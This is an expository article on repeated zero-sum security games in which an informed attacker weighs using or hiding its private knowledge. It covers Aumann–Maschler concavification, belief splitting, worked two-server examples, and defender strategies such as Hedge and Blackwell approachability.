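# Can an attacker gain in the long run by hiding what it knows? Repeated zero-sum security games

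## The informed attacker and the learning defender

In a repeated zero-sum game with incomplete information on one side, two players play the same game many times, whatever one gains the other loses, and only one of them knows exactly what the stakes are. Many security problems have roughly this form. Rangers in a wildlife reserve do not know what a gang of poachers is after or how capable it is, but they find its traces month after month and can redirect their patrols. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* and point out that an attacker who knows the defender is collecting data can choose what data to leave behind.

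The attacker gains from its knowledge only by acting on it, and the defender sees those actions. Attacking the most valuable target gives the highest immediate payoff but shows the defender what to protect later. The attacker could instead spread its attacks as though it had no particular aim, or deliberately attack the wrong target, but either choice lowers its immediate payoff. The question is whether it can recover that loss in the long run while the defender keeps learning. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) calls this "the dilemma of the informed player", who cannot use private information without revealing some of it.

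### The two-server game

A small example puts numbers on the dilemma. A company runs two servers, and one of them holds what an attacker wants. Each server is equally likely to be the valuable one. The attacker knows which one it is, but the defender knows only the odds. In each round, the attacker hits one server and the defender guards one, with both choosing at the same time. The attacker scores 10 if it hits the valuable server while the defender is guarding the other one, and 0 otherwise.

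| Attacker hits | Defender guards | Payoff if server 1 is valuable | Payoff if server 2 is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | Server 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Server 1 | Server 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Server 2 | Server 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Server 2 | Server 2 | 0 | 0 |

After each round, both sides see which server the attacker hit and which one the defender guarded. The defender does not see the payoff, so it cannot tell whether a hit on an unguarded server did any harm. Apart from the servers, the game is a standard example. *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with the same payoffs, and Renault works through a version with 1 in place of 10.

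The dilemma depends on two rules that may look arbitrary. The first is that the players don't see their payoffs during the game. Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi (2020), in *Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games*, explain that if they could, the uninformed side would eventually work out the secret from the payoffs alone, and disguising one's actions would be pointless. They use the rule to model payoffs that arrive only at the end of a long contest. A data theft that nobody notices for a year would fit. The second rule is that the secret stays the same throughout. If a new valuable server were chosen at random before every round, past attacks would reveal nothing about the current target, and the attacker could use its knowledge each time without weakening its position in later rounds.

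### Types, beliefs and strategies

Game theorists call the secret fact the attacker's *type*, or the *state*. It determines which payoff table applies. The two types here are "server 1 is valuable" and "server 2 is valuable". The *prior* is the probability the defender assigns to each type before play, here 1/2. The defender revises this probability as attacks come in, and the revised probability is its *belief*.

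The revision follows Bayes' rule, which weighs each type by how likely it made the attack that the defender saw. Let p be the current belief that server 1 is valuable. Let a be the probability that the attacker hits server 1 when server 1 is valuable, and b the probability that it hits server 1 when server 2 is. After a hit on server 1, the new belief is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If the attacker always attacks the valuable server, then a is 1 and b is 0, and one hit on server 1 moves the defender's belief from 1/2 to certainty. If it attacks the valuable server with probability 3/4 in each round, the defender learns more slowly. One hit on server 1 then moves the belief from 1/2 to 3/4, and a second moves it to 9/10. If a equals b, the two cancel and the belief does not change.

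That last case is *non-revealing play*: the attacker behaves the same way whatever its type, so the defender learns nothing by watching it. In *misleading play*, one type copies what another type would do. For example, an attacker who wants server 2 plays misleadingly if it hits server 1 because an attacker who wanted server 1 would do so. Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, study a simple form of misleading play called "imitative deception", in which the attacker pretends to have different payoffs from its real ones. The two notions overlap. If both types hit server 1 in every round, one is copying the other, and a defender who knows the plan learns nothing from the attacks.

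The condition "who knows the plan" matters because the defender needs values for a and b to apply Bayes' rule, and those values describe the attacker's strategy, which the defender does not observe. Renault makes the same point about the formal model, in which the uninformed player can compute its belief only if it knows the informed player's strategy. A defender who assumes that the attacker always hits the valuable server becomes certain after one round which server that is, so a single feint makes it certain of the wrong one. In the next round it guards server 1, and the attacker takes 10 from server 2. A defender who allowed for feints would have changed its belief less, or not at all.

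A *mixed strategy* is a plan that chooses actions at random with set probabilities, such as tossing a coin each round to decide which server to guard. Players need mixed strategies because an opponent can exploit a predictable plan. If the attacker hit server 1 every time, the defender would always guard it. The *value* of a zero-sum game is the average payoff that the attacker can guarantee itself whatever the defender does, and that the defender can keep the attacker from exceeding whatever the attacker does. When players can use mixed strategies, every game with finitely many actions and rounds has exactly one such payoff. The average is taken over the random draw of the type as well as the rounds, so the figures below are what the attacker can expect before it learns which server is the valuable one.

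### Using the secret and ignoring it

In a single-round game, the attacker has no later rounds to consider, so it attacks the valuable server. If the defender guards server 1, the attacker earns 0 when server 1 is the valuable one and 10 when server 2 is, which averages 5. Guarding server 2 gives the same average, and so does any mixture of the two. A defender who tosses a coin leaves the valuable server open only half the time, so the attacker cannot do better and the one-shot value is 5.

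If the game runs for n rounds and the attacker does the same thing every time, it earns 5 on average in the first round. The defender then knows the type and guards the right server from the second round on, so the attacker earns nothing more. Its average per round is 5/n, which is 1 over five rounds and 0.05 over a hundred. The average falls only because the defender learns. A defender who ignored the evidence and kept tossing its coin would lose 5 per round on average, however long the game ran.

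Suppose the attacker ignores what it knows and tosses a coin each round to decide which server to attack. Whatever the defender does, half of these attacks land on the unguarded server, and half the time the unguarded server is the valuable one. A quarter of the attacks therefore gain 10, so the attacker averages 2.5 per round. That is half of what it could get in a single round, but the defender learns nothing, so the attacker can keep gaining this average every round. Random attacks and the open attack both gain a total of 5 over two rounds, but over ten rounds random attacks gain 25 while the open attack still gains 5.

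In this game, no mix of using and hiding what it knows lets the attacker beat the coin over a long contest. The concavification theorem, a general formula for the attacker's long-run value, gives exactly 2.5 here.

### Advantage over what?

Whether 2.5 counts as a gain depends on the baseline, and writers on the subject do not always use the same one.

One comparison is with a defender who knows the attacker's type and therefore guards the valuable server in every round. The complete-information value is then 0, so an attacker who hides its secret is better off by 2.5 per round. By the same comparison, hiding the secret is better than using it openly, because an attacker who uses it openly soon faces a defender who knows it.

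The informed attacker can also be compared with one who knows nothing. Jacquemet and Koessler ran this case as a control, with neither player informed, and its value is again 2.5 a round. By this comparison, the long-run gain from the secret is zero. The informed attacker does well by hiding what it knows because this keeps the defender uncertain, and that uncertainty is worth 2.5 a round to any attacker.

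The third comparison is with a single round, where the attacker benefits from using its secret and earns 5. Repetition halves that payoff. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of the same loss with the roles reversed, where the defender has the secret. The defender hides two treasures among three places and can guard one place at a time. If the attacker strikes only once, it can expect to win 1/3 of a treasure. If the game repeats forever, it wins about 0.38 of a treasure per round, because the defender must either reveal where the treasures are by how it guards them or guard them less effectively to keep the secret.

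The informed player benefits less from its information in the two-server game than in some other games. Conitzer and colleagues note that a player can freely use information that is of no use to the opponent, but that in general it is best to exploit a secret only partly. The three comparisons can give different answers in any of these games, so a claim that deception helps means little unless we know which comparison it is based on.

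### Arms control and Enigma

The theory began as a study of arms negotiations. Between 1965 and 1968, the mathematicians Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on what the agency called gradual disarmament. American and Soviet negotiators met repeatedly, and neither side knew the other's arsenal. A proposal that helped one side in one session could reveal information that the other side would use in the next. Aumann shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics with Thomas Schelling, and the prize committee described the problem as a choice between taking short-run gains at the risk of exposure and concealing the information to gain more in the future.

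Their model combined two recent ideas, the theory of repeated games and John Harsanyi's way of treating a player's ignorance as a probability distribution over possible games. The results appeared in 1966, 1967 and 1968 in reports to the agency that hardly anyone could obtain. The game theorist Sylvain Sorin recalls knowing the reports in 1978 only by their codes, such as ACDA ST/80, until a colleague gave him copies. MIT Press published them in 1995 as a book by Aumann and Maschler. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026), a paper on games in continuous time, still builds on their finding that an informed player should sometimes reveal its information gradually.

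The dilemma is older than the theory. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate it with the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who read German messages enciphered on Enigma machines but held back from acting on some of them so that they could keep reading. In June 1943 the U.S. War Department (1943) approved an agreement with the British that adopted their regulations for this intelligence, known as Ultra. Under these rules, a temporary tactical advantage did not justify any risk to the source. Commanders could not attack a specific target revealed by Ultra unless they had also sent out reconnaissance, and pilots could be told only details that a reconnaissance flight might have supplied. According to the regulations, if the enemy became suspicious, the source "would probably forever be lost" on all fronts at once.

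The rules show how the Allies judged the trade-off between using the secret and hiding it, but not how much their caution gained them. Under them, a scouting plane gave the Germans an innocent explanation for the attack that followed, so the Allies could use the secret while hiding it. The attacker in the two-server game has no such cover because its opponent sees every move, so it can hide the secret only by not using it. Sorin notes that hiding information and not using it become different things once the opponent sees only a signal of each move.

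### Three positions

There are three main answers to whether an attacker gains by hiding what it knows. One is that, over a long contest, an attacker can gain more by ignoring its secret information or revealing only part of it than by exploiting it openly. *Smart Jammer and LTE Network Strategies in An Infinite-Horizon Zero-Sum Repeated Game* (Aziz, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulated jammer that disguises its type for this reason.

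A careful defender can limit the attacker's gain by choosing a strategy that keeps the attacker's long-run average payoff no higher than the value of the game, however the attacker bluffs.

Third, the large gains come from naive defenders, who learn from each attack as though the attacker were not planning around their learning. Nguyen and colleagues found that the attacker's benefit from deception was significant against such a defender but shrank drastically once the defender took deception into account.

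## The case that hiding pays

The strongest form of the claim that hiding pays allows some revelation. A patient attacker, one that cares about its average payoff over a long contest, should reveal its type only as far as doing so raises that average. Depending on the game, that can mean revealing nothing or revealing everything in the first round.

Aumann and Maschler worked out how much the attacker should reveal. They first calculated what the attacker would earn if it ignored its secret, for every belief the defender might hold. They then asked whether the attacker could do better by changing the defender's belief.

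### What the attacker earns by ignoring its secret

An attacker who ignores its type plays the same way whichever payoff table applies, so its expected payoff depends only on the average of the tables. Suppose the defender in the two-server game believes with probability p that server 1 is the valuable one. The averaged table is then:

| Attacker hits | Defender guards server 1 | Defender guards server 2 |
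|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 0 | 10p |
| Server 2 | 10(1 − p) | 0 |

The value of this averaged game is the *non-revealing value*, u(p). If the attacker hits server 1 with probability x, it earns an average of 10(1 − p)(1 − x) when the defender guards server 1 and 10px when the defender guards server 2. The attacker is guaranteed only the smaller of these averages, which is largest when the two are equal, at x = 1 − p. Substituting this x into either average gives u(p) = 10p(1 − p).

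At even odds, u is 2.5, as before. At a belief of 9/10 it is 0.9, because the defender guards server 1 nine times in ten and the attacker has to aim most of its attacks at the server that probably holds nothing. Plotted against p, u forms an arch that peaks at 2.5 in the middle and falls to 0 at both ends, where the defender is certain.

### The concavification theorem

A function is concave if a straight line joining any two points of its graph never passes above the graph. The arch is concave. In other games the graph of u has dips, and a line across a dip passes above the graph. The *concavification* of u, or cav u, is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u everywhere, and its graph has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph of u.

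Let v_n(p) be the value of the game with n rounds and prior p. Aumann and Maschler proved that v_n(p) tends to cav u(p) as n grows. Jacquemet and Koessler note that the value never rises as the game gets longer. It also never drops below cav u(p), so the attacker can secure cav u(p) per round in a game of any length, but hardly anything more in a very long one.

The attacker does not need to know how long the contest will last, because each player has a single strategy that is close to optimal in every sufficiently long game. Renault calls this property having a uniform value. Neyman (2026) states in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, without including the proof, that both sides also have strategies that stay close to optimal despite small errors about how much weight each player puts on later rounds.

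### How the attacker secures cav u

A full proof must show that the attacker can get cav u(p) and that the defender can stop it from getting more. The defender's part needs different tools and supports the case for careful defence. Tomala (2021) sets out the attacker's part in a few lines in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*.

For any defender belief q, the attacker can guarantee itself at least u(q) per round by ignoring its type and always playing the best mixed strategy for the averaged game.

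The attacker can also choose which beliefs the defender will end up with. It can lead the defender to belief p₁ with probability λ₁ and belief p₂ with probability λ₂. The only restriction is that these beliefs average out to the prior p, so λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ = p. This holds because a defender who knows the attacker's strategy and applies Bayes' rule cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction, so no strategy can mislead it on average.

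Before the first round the attacker draws a label s, either 1 or 2, from a lottery whose odds depend on its type:

- type 1 draws label s with probability λₛpₛ / p
- type 2 draws label s with probability λₛ(1 − pₛ) / (1 − p)

The probabilities for type 1 add up to 1 because λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ equals p, and the same goes for type 2. Label s has overall probability λₛpₛ + λₛ(1 − pₛ), which is λₛ. By Bayes' rule, anyone who learns the label then believes in type 1 with probability λₛpₛ / λₛ, which is pₛ, as the attacker intended. Game theorists call this the *splitting lemma*. For example, a prior of 1/2 splits into beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4 with equal weight if type 1 draws label 1 with probability 3/4 and type 2 draws it with probability 1/4.

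Once it has a label s, the attacker ignores everything else it knows and plays the best mix for the averaged game at belief pₛ in every round. This earns it at least u(pₛ) after label s, and at least λ₁u(p₁) + λ₂u(p₂) overall. On the graph, that sum is the height at p of the line joining the points of u at p₁ and p₂. The attacker picks the pair of beliefs whose line is highest at p, and that height is cav u(p). With more than two types it may need more than two labels, but the argument is the same.

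The calculation assumed that the defender learns the label, but in the real game nobody announces one. Tomala closes this gap by comparing the two cases. If the attacker announced the label, it would be sure of cav u(p). When the label stays private, the defender can no longer choose its moves according to it. The defender therefore has fewer strategies, and the attacker can be sure of at least cav u(p). The original game already allows this, because the attacker can create a private label by tossing a coin in secret.

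Conitzer and colleagues describe the same plan as a one-time signal. The long-run value equals the value of a one-round game in which an adviser who knows the type and favours the attacker first makes a public announcement. The attacker decides once, at the start, how much to reveal. The defender may need several rounds to work out the label from the attacks, and that delay can only help the attacker.

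Splitting never helps the attacker in the two-server game. The graph of u is an arch, and no line between two points on it passes above it, so cav u equals u. Moving the defender's belief to 3/4 or 1/4 would give the attacker 10 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 1.875 per round, less than the 2.5 it gets by hiding everything.

### A weaker guard: the full-revelation game

Jacquemet and Koessler pair this game with another in which hiding is a mistake. Their version is abstract, but its payoffs fit the same two servers if guarding a server stops only part of the damage. A hit on the valuable server now gives the attacker 6 if the defender is guarding the other server and 4 if the defender is guarding the valuable one.

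| Attacker hits | Defender guards | Payoff if server 1 is valuable | Payoff if server 2 is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | Server 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Server 1 | Server 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Server 2 | Server 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Server 2 | Server 2 | 0 | 4 |

A defender who knows the type guards the valuable server and limits the attacker to 4, so the complete-information value is 4 for both types. An attacker who always attacks the valuable server earns 5 on average in the first round, when the defender does not yet know the type, and 4 in every later round. Its average over n rounds is therefore 4 + 1/n.

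If the attacker hides what it knows instead, then at even odds a hit on the guarded server is worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and a hit on the unguarded one is worth (6 + 0)/2 = 3. If both sides choose by coin toss, the attacker gets 2.5, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. So u(1/2) is 2.5, as in the two-server game, but here hiding lowers the attacker's payoff by 1.5 in every round.

The value of u is 4 at p = 0, falls to 2.4 at p = 2/5, rises to 2.5 at p = 1/2, falls back to 2.4 at p = 3/5 and rises to 4 at p = 1. A string pulled tight over this graph touches it only at the two ends and is level at 4. The best split therefore makes the defender certain, moving its belief to either 0 or 1.

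Hiding fails here because half of the disguised attacks land on a worthless server, and the gain from misplacing the guard does not make up for that. Suppose a hit on the valuable server earns the attacker b when the guard is elsewhere and a when the guard is there. At even odds, attacking openly earns a per round in the long run, and hiding earns (a + b)/4. Hiding is better only if b is more than three times a, which means the guard must cut the attacker's payoff from a hit by more than two thirds. With b at 6, the guard would have to bring that payoff below 2.

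### The partial-revelation game

In the last of Jacquemet and Koessler's games, neither extreme is best. The attacker chooses Top or Bottom and the defender has three responses.

| Attacker plays | Defender plays | Payoff to type 1 | Payoff to type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 9 | 3 |
| Top | Center | 3 | 9 |
| Top | Right | 6 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 9 | 3 |
| Bottom | Center | 3 | 9 |
| Bottom | Right | 0 | 6 |

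Left and Center resemble specialised defences. Whichever action the attacker chooses, type 1 earns 3 against Center and 9 against Left, while type 2 earns 9 against Center and 3 against Left. Right is a general-purpose defence. Against it, the attacker earns 6 with the action that suits its type (Top for type 1, Bottom for type 2) and 0 with the other.

If the attacker always takes the action that suits its type, it earns 6 in the first round. The defender then knows which specialised defence to use and holds the attacker to 3 in every later round. If the attacker hides its type completely, the defender treats the two types as equally likely. It would lose an average of (9 + 3)/2 = 6 by playing Left or Center. By playing Right, it loses an average of (6 + 0)/2 = 3 whatever the attacker does. So it plays Right, and the attacker again gets 3.

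The better plan is the lottery from the proof. Type 1 commits itself to Top for the whole contest with probability 3/4 and to Bottom with probability 1/4, and type 2 does the reverse. When the defender sees Top in the first round, its belief in type 1 moves from 1/2 to 3/4 and then stays there, because nothing the attacker does afterwards carries any more information. The defender's options now cost it:

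- Left: 3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 3 = 7.5
- Center: 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 9 = 4.5
- Right: 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 0 = 4.5

After Bottom, the figures for Left and Center swap. Either way, the attacker averages at least 4.5 per round, which is 50% more than it would get by hiding everything or revealing everything.

The attacker cannot do better than that in the long run. The graph of u is shaped like an M, with a height of 3 at beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1 and peaks of 4.5 at 1/4 and 3/4. Between the peaks cav u is level, so cav u(1/2) is 4.5. At a belief of 3/4, the defender would like to use Center against the likelier type, but it would lose 9 one time in four, so Center is no better than Right. The attacker takes the action that suits its type three times out of four, compared with half the time for a fully disguised attacker.

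Each type misleads the defender one time in four by copying the other type's usual action throughout the game. A type 1 attacker who has drawn Bottom earns nothing for as long as the defender plays Right, and the average of 4.5 includes such cases. This attacker would be tempted to switch to Top, its usual action, but if both types always made that kind of switch, their actions would reveal the type completely and the long-run payoff would fall back to 3.

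### Reading the answer from the graph

The three games have these values at even odds:

| Game | One round | Hide everything | Reveal everything (long run) | Best long-run plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-server | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Full-revelation | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Partial-revelation | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

In a game with two types, the attacker's best plan depends on the shape of u. The height of u at the prior is the long-run payoff from full concealment. The ends of u are the complete-information values, so the height at the prior of a straight line joining them is the long-run payoff from full revelation. The attacker should hide everything if u is concave throughout, and reveal everything if u never rises above the line. In other cases, hiding is best if the lowest concave curve that lies on or above u touches u at the prior. Otherwise, the attacker should split the defender's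 belief between the nearest points on either side where the curve touches u.

Hiding can be a mistake even when u is concave near the prior. In the full-revelation game, u is concave between 2/5 and 3/5, yet revealing everything would raise the attacker's payoff from 2.5 to 4. An attacker that tried only a small leak, splitting the belief into 2/5 and 3/5, would see its payoff fall to 2.4 and might well conclude that secrecy was helping.

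The attacker has a reason to reveal information only because it has to act. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) covers zero-sum games in which the informed side sends a message and the other side makes the only decision. Whatever the receiver believes, its best choice is the one that is worst for the sender under that belief. The sender's payoff is therefore the minimum of several linear functions of the belief, which makes it concave, so the sender does best to convey nothing. An attacker also has moves of its own, and matching them to its type gives away information about that type. It never benefits from the defender knowing more, but it does gain from choosing better attacks.

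### What the secret itself is worth

In a zero-sum game, having a secret never hurts an attacker who plays well. The attacker can always act as though it knew nothing, which secures u(p) whatever the defender does, so v_n(p) is at least u(p) for every n. This holds even when the defender knows the attacker has inside information. Outside zero-sum games, that knowledge can matter a great deal, since a buyer may refuse to deal with a seller who has inspected the goods. An attacker can still end up worse off for having the secret if it cannot resist using it, as happens to the open attacker in any two-server game of three rounds or more.

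By the same reasoning, when the defender sees every action, an attacker who conceals its type completely gets exactly what an uninformed attacker would get. Such an attacker behaves identically whatever its type, so an uninformed attacker could use the same strategy and expect the same payoff. The long-run value of knowing the secret is cav u(p) − u(p), which at even odds is 0 in the two-server game and 1.5 in each of the others. So the secret has lasting value only in the games where the attacker should reveal at least part of it.

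Even in the two-server game, the informed attacker has an advantage when the game is short, because it can use its secret in the last round, when giving it away no longer matters. If it picks a server by coin toss until the last round and then attacks the valuable one, it averages 2.5 + 2.5/n over n rounds. Jacquemet and Koessler calculate that this strategy is optimal for games of up to three rounds and very nearly optimal for longer ones. Over five rounds it averages 3.00, compared with 3.07 for the best possible strategy.

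### Long-run goals other than the average

The theorem concerns average payoffs, but an attacker may care only whether it keeps getting in, or whether its successes stay above a certain frequency. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends the attacker's half of the theorem to all *tail-measurable* payoffs. Changing what happened in any finite number of rounds does not affect these payoffs. They include the long-run average but not a discounted sum, in which early rounds count for more.

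For every such payoff, the most the attacker can guarantee is again cav u(p), where u is now the value of the infinite game in which neither side knows the type. The attacker can still guarantee this by revealing once, at the start. Revealing gradually gains it nothing, because with this kind of payoff waiting does not hurt the defender, who could start playing well only after the attacker had revealed all it was going to.

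The other half may fail. With average payoffs, the amount the attacker can guarantee equals the amount the defender can hold it to. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game in which these amounts differ. There are two equally likely types, and the players take turns choosing left or right. If the defender goes left infinitely often, type 1 gets −1 and type 2 gets 2. If the defender eventually stops going left but the attacker goes left infinitely often, type 1 gets −2 and type 2 gets 1. Otherwise both types get 0.

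Here the non-revealing value is 0 when the defender gives type 1 a probability of 1/2 or 2/3, and 1 when the defender is certain of type 2. The attacker can therefore use a lottery in which type 2 reveals itself half the time and type 1 never does. With probability 1/4 the defender becomes certain of type 2, and otherwise its belief in type 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This guarantees the attacker 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4.

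But an attacker who knows the defender's strategy can get about 1/2. The attacker goes right for a long time, until it is almost settled whether the defender will keep going left forever. If so, both types keep going right, and their average payoff is (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2. If not, type 1 keeps going right and gets 0, while type 2 switches to left and gets 1, so the average is again 1/2. No defender strategy prevents this, so the game has no value, and where the outcome falls between 1/4 and 1/2 depends on which player can anticipate the other. The attacker keeps its guarantee, but cav u no longer limits what it might get.

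### Computing when to reveal

Even with the theorem, the best split may be hard for the attacker to find. Conitzer and colleagues studied repeated security games in which the defender holds the secret, and proved that computing the value of such a game is NP-hard even when all the treasures, locations and guards are identical. This means no fast general method exists unless P equals NP.

Recent progress has come in *differential games*, where the players steer continuously through space, as a drone and its pursuer do. The solver in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* builds on belief splitting. At each time step the informed player needs at most as many actions as there are types, and each action moves the opponent's belief to a new value. The solver adjusts the odds of those actions and works out the best steering for each set of odds. It was tested on Hexner's game, in which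 the informed player has one of two possible targets and wants to end up close to it while keeping its opponent away. The known solution is to move identically for both targets until a critical time and then reveal the target completely. The solver recovered this solution in under a minute, with the switch about halfway through the game. An earlier method took five minutes.

Its speed also lets the player recalculate during play. In a simulated drone landing with random disturbances to the attacker's velocity, each recalculation averaged about 72 milliseconds. Over 1,600 runs, recalculating lowered the drone's average cost by about 0.1 compared with following the original plan.

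Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, looked for the best moment to stop hiding. In their pursuit game, the evader moves more powerfully either horizontally or vertically, and the pursuer does not know which. The pursuer starts out much stronger, but its control weakens over the ten time units of the chase as the evader's grows. While hiding its type, the evader has to move in a way that either type could have produced, so it gives up some of its advantage. In all four simulated versions, the evader's expected payoff was highest when it hid its type at first and revealed it partway through. When the shift in power was more abrupt, the best moment to reveal was closer to the shift, and the evader gained more by hiding first.

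Delay helps the evader in these chases because they have a fixed end and the balance of power changes before it. The repeated server games have neither feature, so the attacker can decide at the start how much to reveal. Milzman and Maity also limit their evader to moving identically for both types or revealing its type completely. Their model excludes lotteries like the one that earns 4.5 in the partial-revelation game, so an evader that could use one might do even better.

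## The case that a careful defender limits the gain

A defender can cap the attacker's long-run average payoff without learning the attacker's type. Because the game is zero-sum, the defender only has to limit its own losses, and it can do so against every type at once. The cap therefore holds whichever type the defender faces and however well the attacker bluffs.

The lowest possible cap depends on what the defender sees after each round. If the defender learns how much it lost in the attack and how much it would have lost with the guard elsewhere, the cap is close to the complete-information value. If it sees only actions, the cap is cav u, which the attacker can guarantee by splitting the defender's belief.

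### When the defender sees the payoffs

Suppose that after each round the defender learns how much it would have lost with each of its possible actions. This is a demanding assumption, because in the two-server game the company would need to know the harm from every attack, including the harm a blocked attack would have done.

The defender's *regret* over n rounds, R, is its total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have done best in hindsight. A bound on regret gives a bound on the attacker's payoff in four steps:

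1. Let v be the complete-information value for the attacker's true type. A defender who knew the type would have a mixed strategy that costs at most v per round on average, whatever the attacker does.
2. Against the attacks that actually happened, that mix would have cost at most nv in total.
3. The cost of a mix is an average of the costs of its actions, so at least one of those actions would have cost no more than the mix. The best single action in hindsight therefore costs at most nv.
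4. The defender's actual loss is the cost of that action plus R, so its average loss is at most v + R/n.

The type-dependent mix appears only in the proof, and the defender never has to know or play it. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, proved the bound for a learner who does not know the payoff table. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the learner's odds before every move, but not how the random draw will come out. If the opponent plays badly, the learner can lose much less than v.

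The defender now needs a method with low regret. One is *Hedge*, which gives every action the same weight at the start. After each round, the defender multiplies each action's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is what the defender would have lost by taking that action and η is a fixed learning rate. It then chooses its next action with probabilities proportional to the weights. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that if losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are K actions, setting η to √(8 ln K / n) keeps the regret over n rounds at or below √(n ln K / 2).

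With two actions and 1,000 rounds, this bound is √(1,000 × 0.693 / 2), or about 18.6. Payoffs in the two-server game run from 0 to 10, so the regret is at most 186, or about 0.19 per round. The complete-information value is 0, so the attacker averages at most 0.19 per round. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so it falls to 0.06 over 10,000 rounds. If the defender saw only actions, the attacker could average 2.5 by tossing a coin.

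The bound overstates the attacker's gain. Each hit on the valuable server makes the defender more likely to guard it, and hits on the other server earn nothing. Over 1,000 hits on the valuable server, the attacker gains about 96 in total, or just under 0.1 per round. A defender who reasoned about this particular game would lose even less, because the first damage report from a hit on the valuable server would identify it. That defender would lose 5 on average and nothing afterwards.

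Hedge is useful because its guarantee holds in any game with bounded payoffs. A more obvious rule, *Follow-the-Leader*, always takes the action that would have done best so far. In the two-server game it also loses only 5, but de Rooij and colleagues give a sequence of losses on which its regret is about n/2, or 5 per round on the scale used here. Hedge avoids this by shifting its odds gradually. If the defender does not know how long the contest will last, it can restart Hedge with a longer planned length whenever the current one runs out, though this makes its regret somewhat larger.

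The uninformed player can learn faster in some games. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, cite earlier work on games with random payoffs that both sides see. In these games, the uninformed player's total extra loss either stays bounded or grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### When the defender sees only actions

A defender who never sees the payoffs cannot run Hedge, because it does not know how much each action loses. But it does know the payoff tables. After each round of the two-server game, it can work out what the attacker would have earned if server 1 were the valuable one and if server 2 were, and keep a running total for each case. One of the two is the attacker's true total. If the defender keeps both at or below an average of 2.5 per round, the attacker cannot average more than 2.5, whichever type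 it is.

The mathematician David Blackwell studied this kind of problem in 1956. *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* (2011) describes his approachability game, in which each round produces a list of numbers instead of a single payoff. One player tries to bring the average of these lists arbitrarily close to a target set, and the other tries to prevent this. Here the list has one entry per type, and the target set contains every pair of averages in which neither exceeds 2.5.

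The defender's rule is short. For each type, it takes the total that the attacker would have earned and subtracts 2.5 for every round played. If the result is positive, that is the type's *excess*, and otherwise the excess is 0. In the next round the defender guards each server with probability equal to that type's share of the total excess. If neither type has an excess, it tosses a coin. A contest might begin like this:

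| Round | Attacker hits | Defender guards | Total if server 1 is valuable | Total if server 2 is valuable | Excesses | Next chance of guarding server 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server 1 | Server 2 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 and 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Server 2 | Server 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Server 1 | Server 2 | 20 | 10 | 12.5 and 2.5 | 5/6 |
| 4 | Server 1 | Server 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 and 0 | 1 |

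Let e₁ and e₂ be the two excesses. The defender guards server 1 with probability q = e₁ / (e₁ + e₂), the first excess's share of the total. The proof that this rule works uses the sum of squares e₁² + e₂², which stays small only if both excesses do.

Suppose the attacker hits server 1. The guard is elsewhere with probability 1 − q, so the first total rises by 10(1 − q) on average and the second does not rise. Both types also use up another 2.5 of their allowance. Weighting each type's expected change by its current excess gives

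e₁ × 10(1 − q) − 2.5(e₁ + e₂) = (e₁ + e₂) × (10q(1 − q) − 2.5).

A hit on server 2 raises the second total by 10q on average, and the weighted change is the same. Since 10q(1 − q) is at most 2.5, the weighted change is never positive, whichever server the attacker hits.

The expected increase in the sum of squares is at most twice this weighted change plus the squares of the changes in a single round, which add up to at most 7.5² + 2.5² = 62.5. After n rounds the expected sum of squares is therefore at most 62.5n, so each excess is at most √(62.5n) in expectation, or about 7.9/√n per round. Under either type, the attacker can therefore expect at most 2.75 per round over 1,000 rounds and at most 2.5 per round in the long run.

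The expression 10q(1 − q) is the non-revealing value u(q). The defender acts as if q were its belief that server 1 is valuable, and guarding server 1 with probability q is its best defence in the averaged game at that belief. But it calculates q by adding up payoffs the attacker might have earned. This requires only the payoff tables and a record of past moves, whereas Bayes' rule would require knowing the attacker's strategy.

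Feints therefore no longer work. An attacker who wants server 2 can hit server 1 to draw the guard there, but it earns nothing from that hit. When it then hits server 2, that server's total rises and draws the guard back.

### Setting the caps in other games

The caps can differ between types. To find them, we draw a straight line that touches cav u at the prior and lies on or above u everywhere. The line's height at p = 1 is the cap for type 1, and its height at p = 0 is the cap for type 2. The average of the two caps, weighted by the prior, is the line's height at the prior, which is cav u(p).

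In the two-server game at even odds, this line is level at 2.5. If the defender believes with probability 3/4 that server 1 is valuable, the line slopes, capping type 1 at 0.625 and type 2 at 5.625, for an average of 1.875 under that belief. The defender gives up more against the type it considers unlikely, and an attacker who wants server 2 can earn 5.625 per round indefinitely.

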